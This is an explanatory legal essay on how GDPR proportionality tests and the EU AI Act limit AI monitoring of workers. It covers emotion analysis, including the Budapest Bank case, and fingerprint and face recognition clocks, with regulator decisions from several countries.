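# Data protection proportionality tests as a limit on AI monitoring of workers

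## What the law asks before an employer may monitor workers

Under European data protection law, an employer must justify collecting information about identifiable workers, and for most monitoring that justification depends on a proportionality test. The employer must have a legitimate aim, the monitoring must help to achieve it, and there must be no equally effective method that is less intrusive. The benefit to the employer must also justify the harm to the workers. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018 and which the United Kingdom kept in adapted form after leaving.

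Under the GDPR, "personal data" means any information relating to an identifiable person, so the exact time a known warehouse worker scanned a box is personal data, just as her home address is. "Processing" covers nearly anything a company can do with such data, from collection to deletion. The "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the employer. The "data subject" is the person the data relate to, here the worker.

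Employers can monitor workers with biometric clocks, which compare a fingerprint or face with a stored template to record who has arrived. Handheld scanners in warehouses log each item and the time between items, and software on office computers can record keystrokes, open windows or screenshots. Call centres use programs that transcribe conversations and rate the agent's tone. Other programs search email and chat for particular words or moods. Scoring systems combine several of these data streams into a score used to rank workers or flag one of them to a manager. AI can extract meaning from video, speech and free text, which once required a human watcher, so employers can check everyone all the time at low cost.

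### Who applies the test

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, an employer that acts as a data controller must be able to demonstrate its own compliance. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators agree on common readings of the law, addresses companies that justify data use by their own legitimate interests in its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). It says they should assess and document each condition for doing so before the processing starts. The EDPB adopted the final version on 10 November 2026.

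The data protection authority, each country's independent regulator, comes after the employer and may act on a complaint or on its own initiative. Courts come last. National courts decide individual cases, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the GDPR when they ask it to.

The CJEU's *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024) shows how long outside review of the test can take. In June 2018, the Dutch tennis association passed its members' contact details to two sponsors for money, and some members complained. The Dutch data protection authority fined the association €525,000 in December 2019, and the association sued. The Amsterdam district court referred questions to the CJEU in September 2022. The CJEU answered in October 2024 and left the Amsterdam court to apply the answer. If workers never complain, a regulator or court may never review how their employer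 applied the test.

It is unsettled how far authorities should defer to an employer's own judgment. The lawyer Etienne Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, takes the final guidelines to mean that authorities should not unduly substitute their own judgment when a controller has acted reasonably, but considers the boundary still unclear.

### The four steps at a shop till

Suppose cash keeps going missing from a shop's till and the owner wants to put a camera above it.

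The first step is to identify a legitimate aim. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and present rather than hypothetical. Protecting money from theft is lawful, and an owner who has counted a shortfall on six evenings can describe a present problem, whereas one who just wants to keep an eye on things cannot. The EDPB's consultation draft of *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) gives the similar example of a neighbourhood watch that wants cameras "for the greater good of society", without pointing to any specific safety problem. It fails this step because its interest is too vague to weigh.

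The next test is suitability, or whether the measure helps to achieve the aim at all. The camera passes if it shows hands going into the drawer, but not if it films only the customers' side of the counter, or if the money is disappearing because the till software rounds prices wrongly, which footage would not reveal.

The monitoring must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim as effectively. The owner could give each cashier a separate drawer and count it at the end of the shift, which would show whose drawer runs short without filming anyone. If she has tried that and the losses continue (for example, because several people have to share a drawer at busy times), the camera is necessary, but she must also justify any sound recording, filming the cashier's face rather than only the drawer, and how long she keeps the footage. Luxembourg has detailed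 rules on these points, which Fronczak (2026) sets out in the guidance note *Luxembourg*. Cameras there may not film a wider area than the purpose requires, record sound, or be installed in changing rooms or canteens. The employer must erase the images within eight days, or thirty if it documents why, though it may keep footage of an actual incident longer for the authorities.

The last step is balancing, which lawyers call proportionality in the strict sense. Even if the owner has a real problem and no better remedy, the camera may burden the cashiers too much, since it would film them for their whole shift. Under the EDPB's draft, the controller considers the nature of the data, the context, the further consequences for the people concerned, and what those people could reasonably expect. The draft also explains that balancing is meant to prevent disproportionate impact, since almost any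 processing has some impact. The owner would probably pass this test if the losses are large and the camera is visible and pointed at the drawer, but probably not if the losses come to a few euros a month.

Luxembourg's rules are firmer than a case-by-case weighing. Fronczak reports that permanent surveillance counts as disproportionate there and that employers must monitor in stages, starting with general checks that identify nobody and moving to named individuals only when a suspicion arises. For email, this means checking the volume and frequency of messages and the size of attachments before opening anyone's work correspondence.

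If the owner later used software to analyze the same footage and time how fast each cashier serves, that would be a new purpose. Under the EDPB's draft, each purpose needs its own valid legal basis, and reusing data also raises the question of whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The owner therefore cannot rely on the result she reached for theft. This matters for AI because software can put old recordings to a new use without anyone installing new equipment.

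### Where the steps sit in the law

No single article of the GDPR lists all four steps. Article 5 sets out general principles that bind the employer whatever its legal ground for processing the data. Personal data must be collected for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", which covers the aim, and must be limited to what those purposes require. This second rule, known as data minimisation, accounts for much of the necessity step.

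An employer needs at least one of the six legal grounds in Article 6(1). Some monitoring rests on a legal obligation, such as a duty to record working hours. Private employers mostly rely on Article 6(1)(f), legitimate interests. The GDPR's preamble gives a person "in the service of the controller" as an example of a relationship in which such an interest could exist. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks, so a town hall that monitors its clerks will usually need another one, such as a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. Like legitimate interests, both of those grounds require the processing to be "necessary".

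The CJEU divides Article 6(1)(f) into three cumulative conditions: a legitimate interest, necessity, and the requirement that the worker's rights and interests do not override the employer's. Suitability is not listed separately, but the necessity condition covers it, since a measure that does nothing for the aim can hardly be necessary for it. Privacy Track's *Assessment of Necessity and Proportionality*, a compliance vendor's glossary entry, lists suitability as a separate step in its summary of the 2019 guidelines of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions. The other two steps are necessity and strict proportionality, and counting the legitimate aim makes four. The EDPB accepts in its draft that necessity and balancing may merge in some cases, because deciding whether an alternative would reasonably do can itself require weighing both sides'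 interests.

Article 9 adds a further requirement for especially sensitive information, including biometric data used to identify someone. Processing such data is forbidden unless it falls under a closed list of exceptions, which does not include legitimate interests. The exceptions that matter most at work are explicit consent and necessity under employment law, where a statute or collective agreement authorises the processing and provides safeguards. A fingerprint clock can therefore be unlawful even if the employer's legitimate-interests assessment is sound. An ordinary camera picture of a cashier is not biometric data until software turns her face into a template that can identify her.

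Article 35 requires an employer to carry out a written impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk. The assessment must cover necessity and proportionality as well as the risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that an assessment is mandatory when an employer processes workers' biometric data to identify them, and that France's authority, the CNIL, also expressly requires one for systematic monitoring of employees' activities, while the British regulator does not.

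The rules differ so much between countries because Article 88 of the GDPR allows member states to adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. Those rules must include measures to protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, and the measures must address workplace monitoring systems, among other matters.

Two older sets of rights underlie the GDPR. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect their essence, be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. The employer's own rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, also count in that balance. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that also binds the United Kingdom,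 protects private life and correspondence and permits interference only where it is lawful and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims. The European Court of Human Rights has developed its own case law on workplace surveillance under that article.

On 21 October 2026, the EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes a new article under which the development and operation of AI systems could rest on legitimate interests. The article is not law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position before February 2027. Since the article would refer back to Article 6(1)(f), necessity and balancing would presumably still apply. Biometric clocks might be affected more directly because, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*,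 the European Commission's original proposal included a new legal basis for using biometric data to verify identity. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

### Why consent rarely helps

Consent is a legal ground for processing personal data, and explicit consent can also lift Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data. But the GDPR defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and workers may not be able to give it freely. A cashier who receives a consent form from the person who sets her shifts and decides on her contract has reason to worry about what will happen if she refuses. Fronczak advises that in Luxembourg consent is very rarely an appropriate basis in employment, and that valid consent to monitoring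 is doubtful because employees are subordinate to their employer. Ropes & Gray sees the same imbalance of power as a problem for employers who want explicit consent to automated decisions.

Consent is also impractical because people can withdraw it at any time. An employer who relied on it for a theft camera would have to switch the camera off whenever one cashier withdrew consent. Employers therefore rely on the legal grounds that contain the word "necessary", and the dispute is then about what that word means.

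### Useful, necessary, strictly necessary

EU law uses "necessary" more narrowly than everyday speech, in which a manager may call a tool necessary because it makes the job easier. According to the EDPB's draft, the concept does not cover what is simply useful for pursuing an interest. The draft relies on *Huber* (2008), a case about a German register of foreign nationals, in which the CJEU held that necessity has an independent meaning in EU law that must reflect the aims of data protection. Companies and member states therefore cannot define it for themselves.

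The test comes from a line of CJEU rulings on legitimate interests, including *Meta Platforms* (2023), on a social network's use of its users' data, and *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), on how long a credit agency could keep records of discharged debts. A court must ascertain that the controller could not reasonably achieve its interest "just as effectively" by means less restrictive of people's rights. The CJEU adds that the grounds for processing without consent must be read restrictively, and that the controller may process data only so far as is strictly necessary. The tennis judgment, on sharing data with sponsors, repeats these requirements and includes the phrase "strictly necessary" in its final ruling. These cases did not concern workplaces, but the same Article 6(1)(f) governs a private employer's use of cameras.

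Although the word "strictly" in the formula favours the worker, "just as effectively" helps the employer. If an alternative has to match the employer's system, then a system that outperforms every alternative starts to look necessary merely because it works better.

The tennis case suggests the CJEU does not read "effectively" quite so literally. The court itself proposed that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their details passed on. Some members would surely have refused, and the sponsors would have received fewer names. Yet the CJEU thought this might still serve the association's interest equally efficiently, and left the Amsterdam court to check. An alternative can therefore count as equally effective even when it yields less data, provided that it still serves the underlying interest. This is an inference from one judgment, and the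 alternative in that case, asking permission, seldom works between employer and employee.

The outcome then depends a lot on how the employer words its aim. If the shop owner says she wants to stop losing cash, separate drawers and an evening count may be enough. If she says she wants to identify on the spot whoever takes any amount at any moment, only the camera will do, so her wording has largely decided the outcome. The EDPB's draft distinguishes the interest (the broader benefit the controller is after) from the purpose (the specific reason for processing the data), which offers some protection. An authority that judges the camera against the owner's interest in not losing money can still ask why counting the drawers would not be enough.

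## Suitability: does the system do what the employer says it does?

Employers rarely lose on the first two steps of the proportionality test, legitimate aim and suitability. Most can cite a lawful reason, such as preventing theft or protecting safety. Suitability requires only some contribution to that aim, so a camera passes even if it catches only one thief in ten. Regulators also have a practical reason to move quickly past suitability. To show that a system does not work, they would need test data held by the employer or its supplier, but they can often find the monitoring disproportionate by identifying a less intrusive alternative.

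Aims sometimes fail, mostly because they are speculative. *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026), a survey by the law firm CMS, reports that the Hungarian data protection authority objects when people film public roads or neighbouring land to protect their cars but can point only to speculative future harm.

### Why the wording of the aim matters

How the shop owner worded her aim largely decided whether her camera was necessary, and the wording of an aim also affects the other steps. Suppose a warehouse loses goods because workers sometimes put them on the wrong shelf, and it logs every scan. The company could describe its aim as finding misplaced items or as improving efficiency.

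If the employer's aim is to find mis-stored items, it is possible to check whether the data help. A record of which box went to which shelf helps to find the box, but a record of how many minutes a worker stood idle does not, so the idle-time data fail the suitability test. The box records must also be necessary. The company may not need the worker's name at all, or may need it only until a supervisor has asked her where she put the box. Once the goods turn up, there is little reason to keep the record. Little is left to weigh at the balancing step, since the data mostly describe the movements of a box.

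If the aim is efficiency, data on idle minutes, scanning speed, walking routes and the length of toilet breaks are all suitable, because each reveals something about how efficiently people work. Less intrusive alternatives look worse, since collecting less data means knowing less about efficiency. The company also has no obvious date for deleting the data, because a business can always become more efficient. Almost all the limits on monitoring must then come from the balancing step, where the employer can weigh the productivity of the entire warehouse against the discomfort of one worker.

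Article 5 of the GDPR requires specified purposes, so an authority can refuse to accept "efficiency" as a single purpose and make the employer justify each use of the data separately. Few cases are lost on the first two steps of the proportionality test, but those steps still matter because an authority that accepts a broad aim gives up much of its ability to object later.

### Budapest Bank

Emotion analysis is harder to accept as suitable because nobody can easily check whether it works. If software labels a caller angry, only the caller could confirm it, whereas a colleague can say who was at the door when a fingerprint clock makes a mistake.

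In 2021 the Hungarian authority learned of such a system at Budapest Bank during another procedure and opened an investigation on its own initiative. It decided the case on 8 February 2022 and summarised it in English in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The bank recorded all its customer service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state. It then sorted customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose from the list whom to call back. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days.

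Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that Budapest Bank's software measured silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. The bank also used it to assess its employees' performance from their voices, and had no system of protections for them. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* likewise reports that the bank used the results to rate the quality of work.

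In its impact assessment, the bank acknowledged that the analysis used AI and posed a high risk to people's fundamental rights. Its documented safeguards were informing customers and giving them a right to object, but it told customers nothing about the voice analysis and had no technical means of handling an objection. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank explained that a notice would have made the introduction to each call too long.

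The bank relied on legitimate interests, but its broad aim weakened its case. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports that the bank named two interests, keeping its customers and making its operations more efficient, and blurred them in its assessment. The difference matters for staff because an interest in keeping customers could justify a list of unhappy callers but does little to justify scoring the employee who answered the phone. The bank also declared the processing necessary for its purposes without considering whether it was proportionate or what interests customers had.

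DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reports that the authority emphasised how badly the software predicted emotions. The authority accepted emotion analysis only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some treatment of patients. According to Lewis Silkin, the technology was not good enough to achieve the bank's objectives in a way proportionate to people's rights.

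The decision rested on more than suitability, though. The authority found breaches of the rules on legal basis, purpose, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design, but did not list a breach of Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. The software's poor performance weakened the bank's claim to a legitimate interest, but the bank would probably have lost even with excellent software, because it hid the analysis from its customers for more than three years.

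The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and fined it 250 million forints, about €650,000. In May 2026, CMS still listed the fine as Hungary's largest under the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

Lawyers differ slightly on what remains permissible. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the authority considered freely given and informed consent the only lawful basis for analysing emotions from voices. CMS reads the authority as hinting at this, and notes that it did not find AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself. Relying on consent leaves some room to analyse customers' voices, since a bank can ask them, but much less to analyse those of call handlers, who can seldom refuse their employer freely.

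### Can software infer emotion from a face or a voice?

The most cited review of whether facial movements reveal emotion is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express an emotion varies a lot between cultures, between situations, and between individuals in the same situation. The same facial movement can also accompany several different emotions.

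EU lawmakers took a similar view in the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Recital 44 refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions and names three shortcomings. Limited reliability means that the software may miss a call handler's anger because she sounds calm. Lack of specificity means that it may mark her as angry when she raises her voice because the customer is hard of hearing. Limited generalisability means that it may work less well for someone whose accent or way of speaking differs from those of the people who supplied its training data.

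A better model would not necessarily solve this. Developers usually train such software on recordings that other people have labelled, so it learns to predict what a listener would think the speaker feels. It could match the listeners almost perfectly and still be wrong about the speaker. Agreement with listeners is enough if the bank only wants to know which calls sounded bad, but not if it wants to know whether an employee resents her customers.

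The review is seven years old and concerns faces, so it does not directly test software that works from voices, such as the bank's. Its finding that expressions indicate emotion better than chance also makes it harder to reject emotion analysis at the suitability step. If suitability means contributing anything at all, a signal slightly better than chance is enough. Regulators who want to reject such a system have to ask, as the Hungarian authority did, whether it works well enough to justify its effects on people, which is a question for the balancing step.

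Inspections are covering accuracy more routinely, at least in Hungary. CMS reports that the authority has since reviewed the use of AI across the banking sector, including how banks validate the accuracy of their models.

### The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work

EU law no longer applies the proportionality test to one group of systems. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition covers supplying such a system as well as using it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not contain the prohibition (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). The maximum fine is €35 million or, for large companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover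 if that is higher.

The details of the ban come mostly from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding. Only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include home offices and video meetings, and it extends the protection to contractors, volunteers and job applicants. It also interprets "emotion" broadly, so a supplier cannot escape the ban by claiming that its software detects an angry attitude rather than anger.

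One of the Commission's examples resembles the Budapest Bank case. A call centre may not use webcams or voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but Article 5(1)(f) does not stop it from tracking customers' emotions, for instance to help staff cope with angry callers. It may also use emotion recognition to train employees, provided that the results are never shared with HR staff and do not affect the employment relationship. If the bank ran its old system today, the ban would cover its scoring of staff, but whether it could rank customers would still depend on the GDPR.

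#### The medical and safety exception

The Commission wants authorities to read this exception narrowly. Therapeutic use covers only certified medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the safety ground against theft or fraud. General stress monitoring does not qualify either, and systems to detect burnout or depression among staff remain illegal. The ban therefore also stops well-meant programmes that some workers might welcome.

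An employer may measure anxiety or boredom only where they create a specific danger, for example when someone operates dangerous machinery or handles dangerous chemicals. Even then, it may not reuse the data to assess performance. The Commission adds that any use under the exception must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and that the assessment should look for less intrusive alternatives, so the proportionality test still applies to the few systems the ban permits. It also insists that necessity must relate to the medical or safety purpose, not to what the employer feels it needs.

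#### What falls outside the ban

The largest gap in the ban on inferring workers' emotions is for text. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the Commission reads it together with the AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which does. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's mood from the rhythm of her typing, but not software that infers it from what she writes. In a call centre, it might cover a program that scores the recording of a call but not one that scores the transcript, although the two could produce much the same judgment about the same person.

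Within its field, however, the ban covers more than the GDPR's special protection for biometric data. That protection applies only if the data allow or confirm someone's identification, a condition the AI Act drops. A voice recording that software analyses for tone can be biometric under the AI Act even if nobody could identify the speaker from the result.

Article 5(1)(f) does not treat physical states as emotions, so it allows a camera that detects a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents. The ban also does not cover merely detecting an obvious expression. In the Commission's example, a broadcaster may count how often its news presenters smile at the camera. A supermarket that set its cashiers an hourly smile target could presumably argue that it was counting smiles without inferring happiness, though the distinction might make little difference to the cashiers.

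The ban also does not cover systems aimed at other people that incidentally record workers, such as software that looks for aggression in a football crowd and also films the stewards. The employer must then take steps to avoid screening its staff and ensure they suffer no adverse effects.

### Where the ban and the test differ

The ban's main advantage is that it does not depend on accuracy. A much better emotion detector would strengthen an employer's argument under the proportionality test, but the detector would still be illegal under Article 5(1)(f), even with a careful impact assessment or signed consent forms. The ban also binds suppliers, whereas the GDPR mainly regulates those who decide how to use personal data. An authority can therefore act against one vendor instead of investigating each of its customers.

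A worker also has less to prove under the ban. There, the main issue is what the software infers and from which data, although she may still need a regulator to find that out. To challenge a system under the GDPR, she may have to argue about the employer's interests and possible alternatives, using documents the employer wrote. Budapest Bank used its system from May 2018 to September 2021, and the authority discovered it by accident. Regulators could also overlook a banned system.

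However, lawmakers have to define a ban's scope in advance, and suppliers can design products that fall outside it. The proportionality test applies to text analysis, smile counts and fatigue cameras whenever they involve personal data, and an authority can judge them by their effect on workers, whatever the technical method. It also applies to systems nobody had thought of when the law was written. The United Kingdom does not apply the AI Act, so only the proportionality test is available there.

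Both rules are needed. Sentiment analysis of employees' messages is probably the worst-protected case, because the ban does not cover it and a regulator has to examine it case by case. The AI Act lets member states close this gap by keeping or adopting rules that protect workers better. The EU has separately adopted fixed prohibitions for platform workers.

### High-risk duties for other monitoring systems

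Most AI systems for monitoring workers are legal under the AI Act but count as high-risk, a category with its own obligations. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, or inform decisions on promotion and dismissal. The Commission published draft guidelines on the category in May 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the guidelines also cover self-employed people and platform workers.

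An employer cannot easily avoid the high-risk category by keeping a manager involved. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that the test is whether the system materially influences decisions about workers, even if a person formally makes them. The Act exempts some minor uses, such as sorting documents, but not systems that profile people. Scoring individual workers on their conduct will normally count as profiling.

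Suppliers of AI systems have most of the duties. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists these as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Employers must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace.

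None of these duties requires the employer to show that it could not manage with less monitoring. A supplier could meet all of them with a system that records every movement in a warehouse, and the employer would still have to justify using it under the GDPR. But the duties could make suitability easier to examine, because the supplier's instructions must state how accurate the system is and the employer must use that information in its impact assessment. Regulators would then have an accuracy figure to start from, which would partly address the problem that suppliers and employers hold the test data.

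The high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including those for employment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported on 27 July. At the end of November, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) gave the same date. Systems already on the market also have a grace period. According to ADVANT Nctm, the Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly, so an employer that keeps an older scoring system largely as it is may not have to meet the high-risk duties even after December 2027.

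## Necessity: fingerprint and face recognition for attendance and access

A fingerprint clock records who arrived at work and when, so biometric attendance systems easily pass the suitability step. They tend to fail on necessity, because a plastic card can record the same thing without collecting biometric data. Authorities in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, France and Türkiye have refused biometric clocks, though several of them accept the same readers on the doors of secure buildings.

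### How good must the alternative be?

Most disputes about biometric clocks come down to whether a card is "equally effective", as the necessity step requires of any less intrusive alternative.

Suppose 300 factory workers swipe a card when they arrive and leave, five days a week. Of those 3,000 weekly swipes, perhaps three are false because someone swiped for a friend who was late. A fingerprint reader would stop nearly all of these. If an alternative must be as accurate as the reader on every swipe, cards are not equally effective here, or in any workplace where somebody has once lent a card. But if the aim is to pay people for the hours they worked, the cards are right 99.9% of the time, and occasional checks by a supervisor at the clock will catch some of the remaining cases.

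The CJEU's formula leaves room for either reading, though the tennis judgment leans towards the second.

French courts have set a stricter test for geolocation. According to Fox Rothschild's *French regulator photo taking time clocks are too invasive* (2020), an employer in France may use it to check working hours only if no other means would do, "however less effective". By that standard, an employer could not use a GPS tracker if a foreman could record the hours in a notebook, even if the notebook were often wrong. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, referred to these rulings when it told several employers that clocks which photograph workers as they badge in were excessive. It reached that view even though a photograph is a compromise between a card and a fingerprint, since it would expose a borrowed card without producing a biometric template.

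In November 2023 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a guide to biometric attendance systems. According to PwC's *El nuevo criterio de la Agencia sobre el tratamiento de control* (2023), the employer must explain why it can no longer use its previous system and show why cards, codes, certificates and contactless readers would not be adequate.

### How a template is made and who keeps it

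When a worker enrols, a sensor captures an image of her finger, hand or face. Software measures features such as the points where the ridges of a fingerprint end or divide, and converts them into a set of numbers called a template. When she next clocks in, the sensor captures a new image, and the software converts it in the same way and compares the result with the template. Two readings of the same finger are never quite identical, so the software accepts any match above a chosen level of similarity. If the employer lowers that level, the system accepts more impostors, but raising it means that more genuine staff are rejected.

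The software can make this comparison in two ways. In authentication, the worker first says who she is, perhaps by presenting a badge, and the software checks her finger against one template. In identification, she presents only her finger, so the software must search a collection of everyone's templates for a match. The EU's directive on platform workers forbids identification but allows authentication.

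In *Règlement biométrie au travail* (2019), the French law lecturer Emmanuel Netter explains the CNIL's binding 2019 rules on biometric access at work. The employer may use the raw image only to calculate the template, may not keep the image, and must delete the template as soon as the worker leaves her job. The rules define a template as something from which nobody can reconstruct the original feature, but Netter considers reconstruction difficult rather than impossible.

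A palm or fingerprint scan stored as code is still biometric data, because the code singles out one person. CottGroup's *The KVKK's Public Announcement on the Processing of Biometric Data* (2026) reports that Türkiye's data protection authority took this position on 27 August 2026, rejecting an argument that employers sometimes make.

A company can replace a leaked password but not a leaked fingerprint. Netter thinks the danger also depends on the body part. A leaked pattern of hand veins would do less damage than a leaked fingerprint, because identity documents and home devices rely heavily on fingerprints. A leaked face template would be worse still, because whoever holds it could find the person in any photograph or video.

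The CNIL's rules therefore depend heavily on who holds the template. In type 1, the template exists only on something the worker carries, such as a badge. In the safest version, the badge compares the finger with the template and sends the employer only a yes or no. In type 2, the employer keeps an encrypted database, but only the worker has the code or key that unlocks her own template. In type 3, the employer can read the whole database by itself. A thief would have to steal type 1 templates one badge at a time, but could take every type 3 template in a single break-in.

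Type 1 is the norm, and CMS's *Biométrie sur les lieux de travail* (2019) describes the other two as exceptions that the employer must justify by special circumstances. Netter gives the CNIL's examples, all places where carrying a badge could spoil sterile conditions: an operating theatre, a food production line, or a clean room for making microprocessors.

### Why Article 9 makes refusal more likely

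An employer with a fingerprint clock also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, and the one for employment law seems to fit best. Spain, for example, has required employers to record working hours since 2019, and an employer there could argue that its fingerprint clock meets this requirement.

datenschutz notizen's *Controlling working times and attendance via the processing of biometric data* explains that, for the AEPD, the duty to record hours does not by itself justify biometrics if the employer can meet it by less intrusive means. PwC also quotes the AEPD's objection that no current Spanish law authorises biometric time recording specifically enough, so an employer could lose its case even with strong evidence that cards are inadequate.

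Protection Report notes that the AEPD also rules out consent at work because of the unequal power between employers and workers. Illinois relies on consent much more, since its biometric law lets companies collect fingerprints from people who have signed a release. Outside employment, the AEPD refuses consent to biometric access control for another reason. High-risk processing must be necessary even if people consent to it, and it is not necessary if a less intrusive option, such as a card, would do.

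Spain had been more permissive before. According to PwC, its Supreme Court approved hand readers for attendance in 2007. Until 2023 the AEPD also treated biometric data as specially protected only when a system identified people, not when it authenticated them. According to Pérez-Llorca's *Understanding the AEPD's Guide to Attendance Monitoring with Biometric Systems* (2023), the guide dropped that distinction after the EDPB had extended special protection to authentication in guidelines on police use of face recognition. A clock that compared a worker's finger only with that worker's own template therefore fell under Article 9.

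According to mind HR's *Italy*, Italy's data protection authority has reaffirmed that businesses may not use biometric systems to check employees' presence except for security purposes. In 2024 the authority fined five companies that had used face recognition to record attendance at the same waste-disposal site. It found that no Italian law provided for this and that the companies could have used badges.

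Türkiye, whose data protection law also treats biometric data as a special category, has taken the firmest position, which the Mondaq account traces to two court rulings. On 10 March 2022 the Constitutional Court found that a municipality had violated the right to data protection by recording working hours with fingerprints, because no clear statute set the scope, limits and safeguards. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, required a necessity and proportionality assessment in a dispute over palm-vein readers, and its plenary session upheld that decision.

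On 29 April 2026 the Personal Data Protection Board turned this case law into a general decision, number 2026/921, which took effect on 2 June. Moroğlu Arseven's *The Principle Decision No. 2026/921 of the Personal Data Protection Board* reports that the Board listed cards with passwords, PINs, attendance sheets and contactless cards as less intrusive methods. The Board called attendance tracking a limited administrative purpose and contrasted it with the severe, irreversible harm that misuse of biometric data can cause. Making a biometric system optional does not make it lawful. Violations can cost employers up to 17,092,242 lira in 2026.

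Law firms differ a little on how absolute the decision is. Mondaq describes biometric attendance as failing "in most cases", which would leave room for exceptions. Gide's *Recent Developments on Data Protection Practices in the Workplace* reports that such systems always fail the proportionality requirement, even with valid explicit consent. CottGroup reads the authority's August announcement the same way. If Gide and CottGroup are right, Turkish employers can no longer justify biometric attendance by showing that their own workers cheat.

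### Evidence that workers clock in for each other

Employers usually justify biometric clocks as a way to prevent "buddy punching", in which one worker clocks in for another. Elsewhere, they have been able to make this argument, but without much success.

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in the United Kingdom, introduced face recognition and fingerprint scanning at 38 sites from May 2017 to record attendance and calculate pay. DLA Piper reports that Serco considered manual sign-in sheets prone to error, and said that a minority of employees abused them and that staff had also misused ID cards. On 23 February 2024 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered Serco to stop. Dalling (2024), in *The ICO Continues to Clamp Down on the Use of Biometric Recognition*, notes that the orders also covered a Jersey subsidiary and seven community trusts.

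The ICO objected that Serco had not provided enough information to show that eliminating card abuse was a necessity rather than a further benefit. It also found too little evidence that Serco had considered other responses, such as disciplining the people responsible. The ICO did not consider it targeted or proportionate to collect biometric data from 2,283 people to deal with misconduct by a minority of them.

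Serco also relied on the employment-law exception without identifying at the start which legal obligation required biometric data, and DLA Piper suspects that no such obligation exists. It failed to tell workers about other ways of clocking in, even when one of them complained. The ICO gave Serco three months to stop the processing and destroy the data it had no legal duty to keep.

The Dutch authority had dealt with a similar argument earlier. In April 2020 it announced a €725,000 fine against a company it did not name. Osborne Clarke's *AP imposes GDPR fine for processing biometric data* (2020) reports that the scanners tracked the hours of 337 current and former workers, mainly to reduce abuse when clocking in and out. According to Inside Privacy's *Dutch Supervisory Authority Fines Company for Processing Biometric Data of Employees*, there had been signs of fraud with the company's badges.

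Dutch law has its own exception for biometric data needed for authentication or security, but the company could not show such a need. It had also kept its badge system running, and Inside Privacy reports that employees could choose between badges and scanning. That probably hurt its case on necessity, since a less intrusive alternative was still in use. It is doubtful that workers felt free to choose badges. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' own summary, *Samenvatting onderzoek*, records that the investigation began with a report that scanning was compulsory, and datenschutz notizen adds that management called in people who refused.

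A German labour court came closest to saying what would justify a fingerprint requirement. It ordered an employer to remove two warnings from the personnel file of an employee who had refused to use a fingerprint clock. Biometric Update's *Biometric time and attendance systems restricted by European data protection rules* lists what the court looked for: misuse of the previous manual system, a significant risk that people would also misuse another kind of system, and earlier false statements by this employee about working hours. The employer's case would be stronger the more abuse there had been and the less other measures could do about it.

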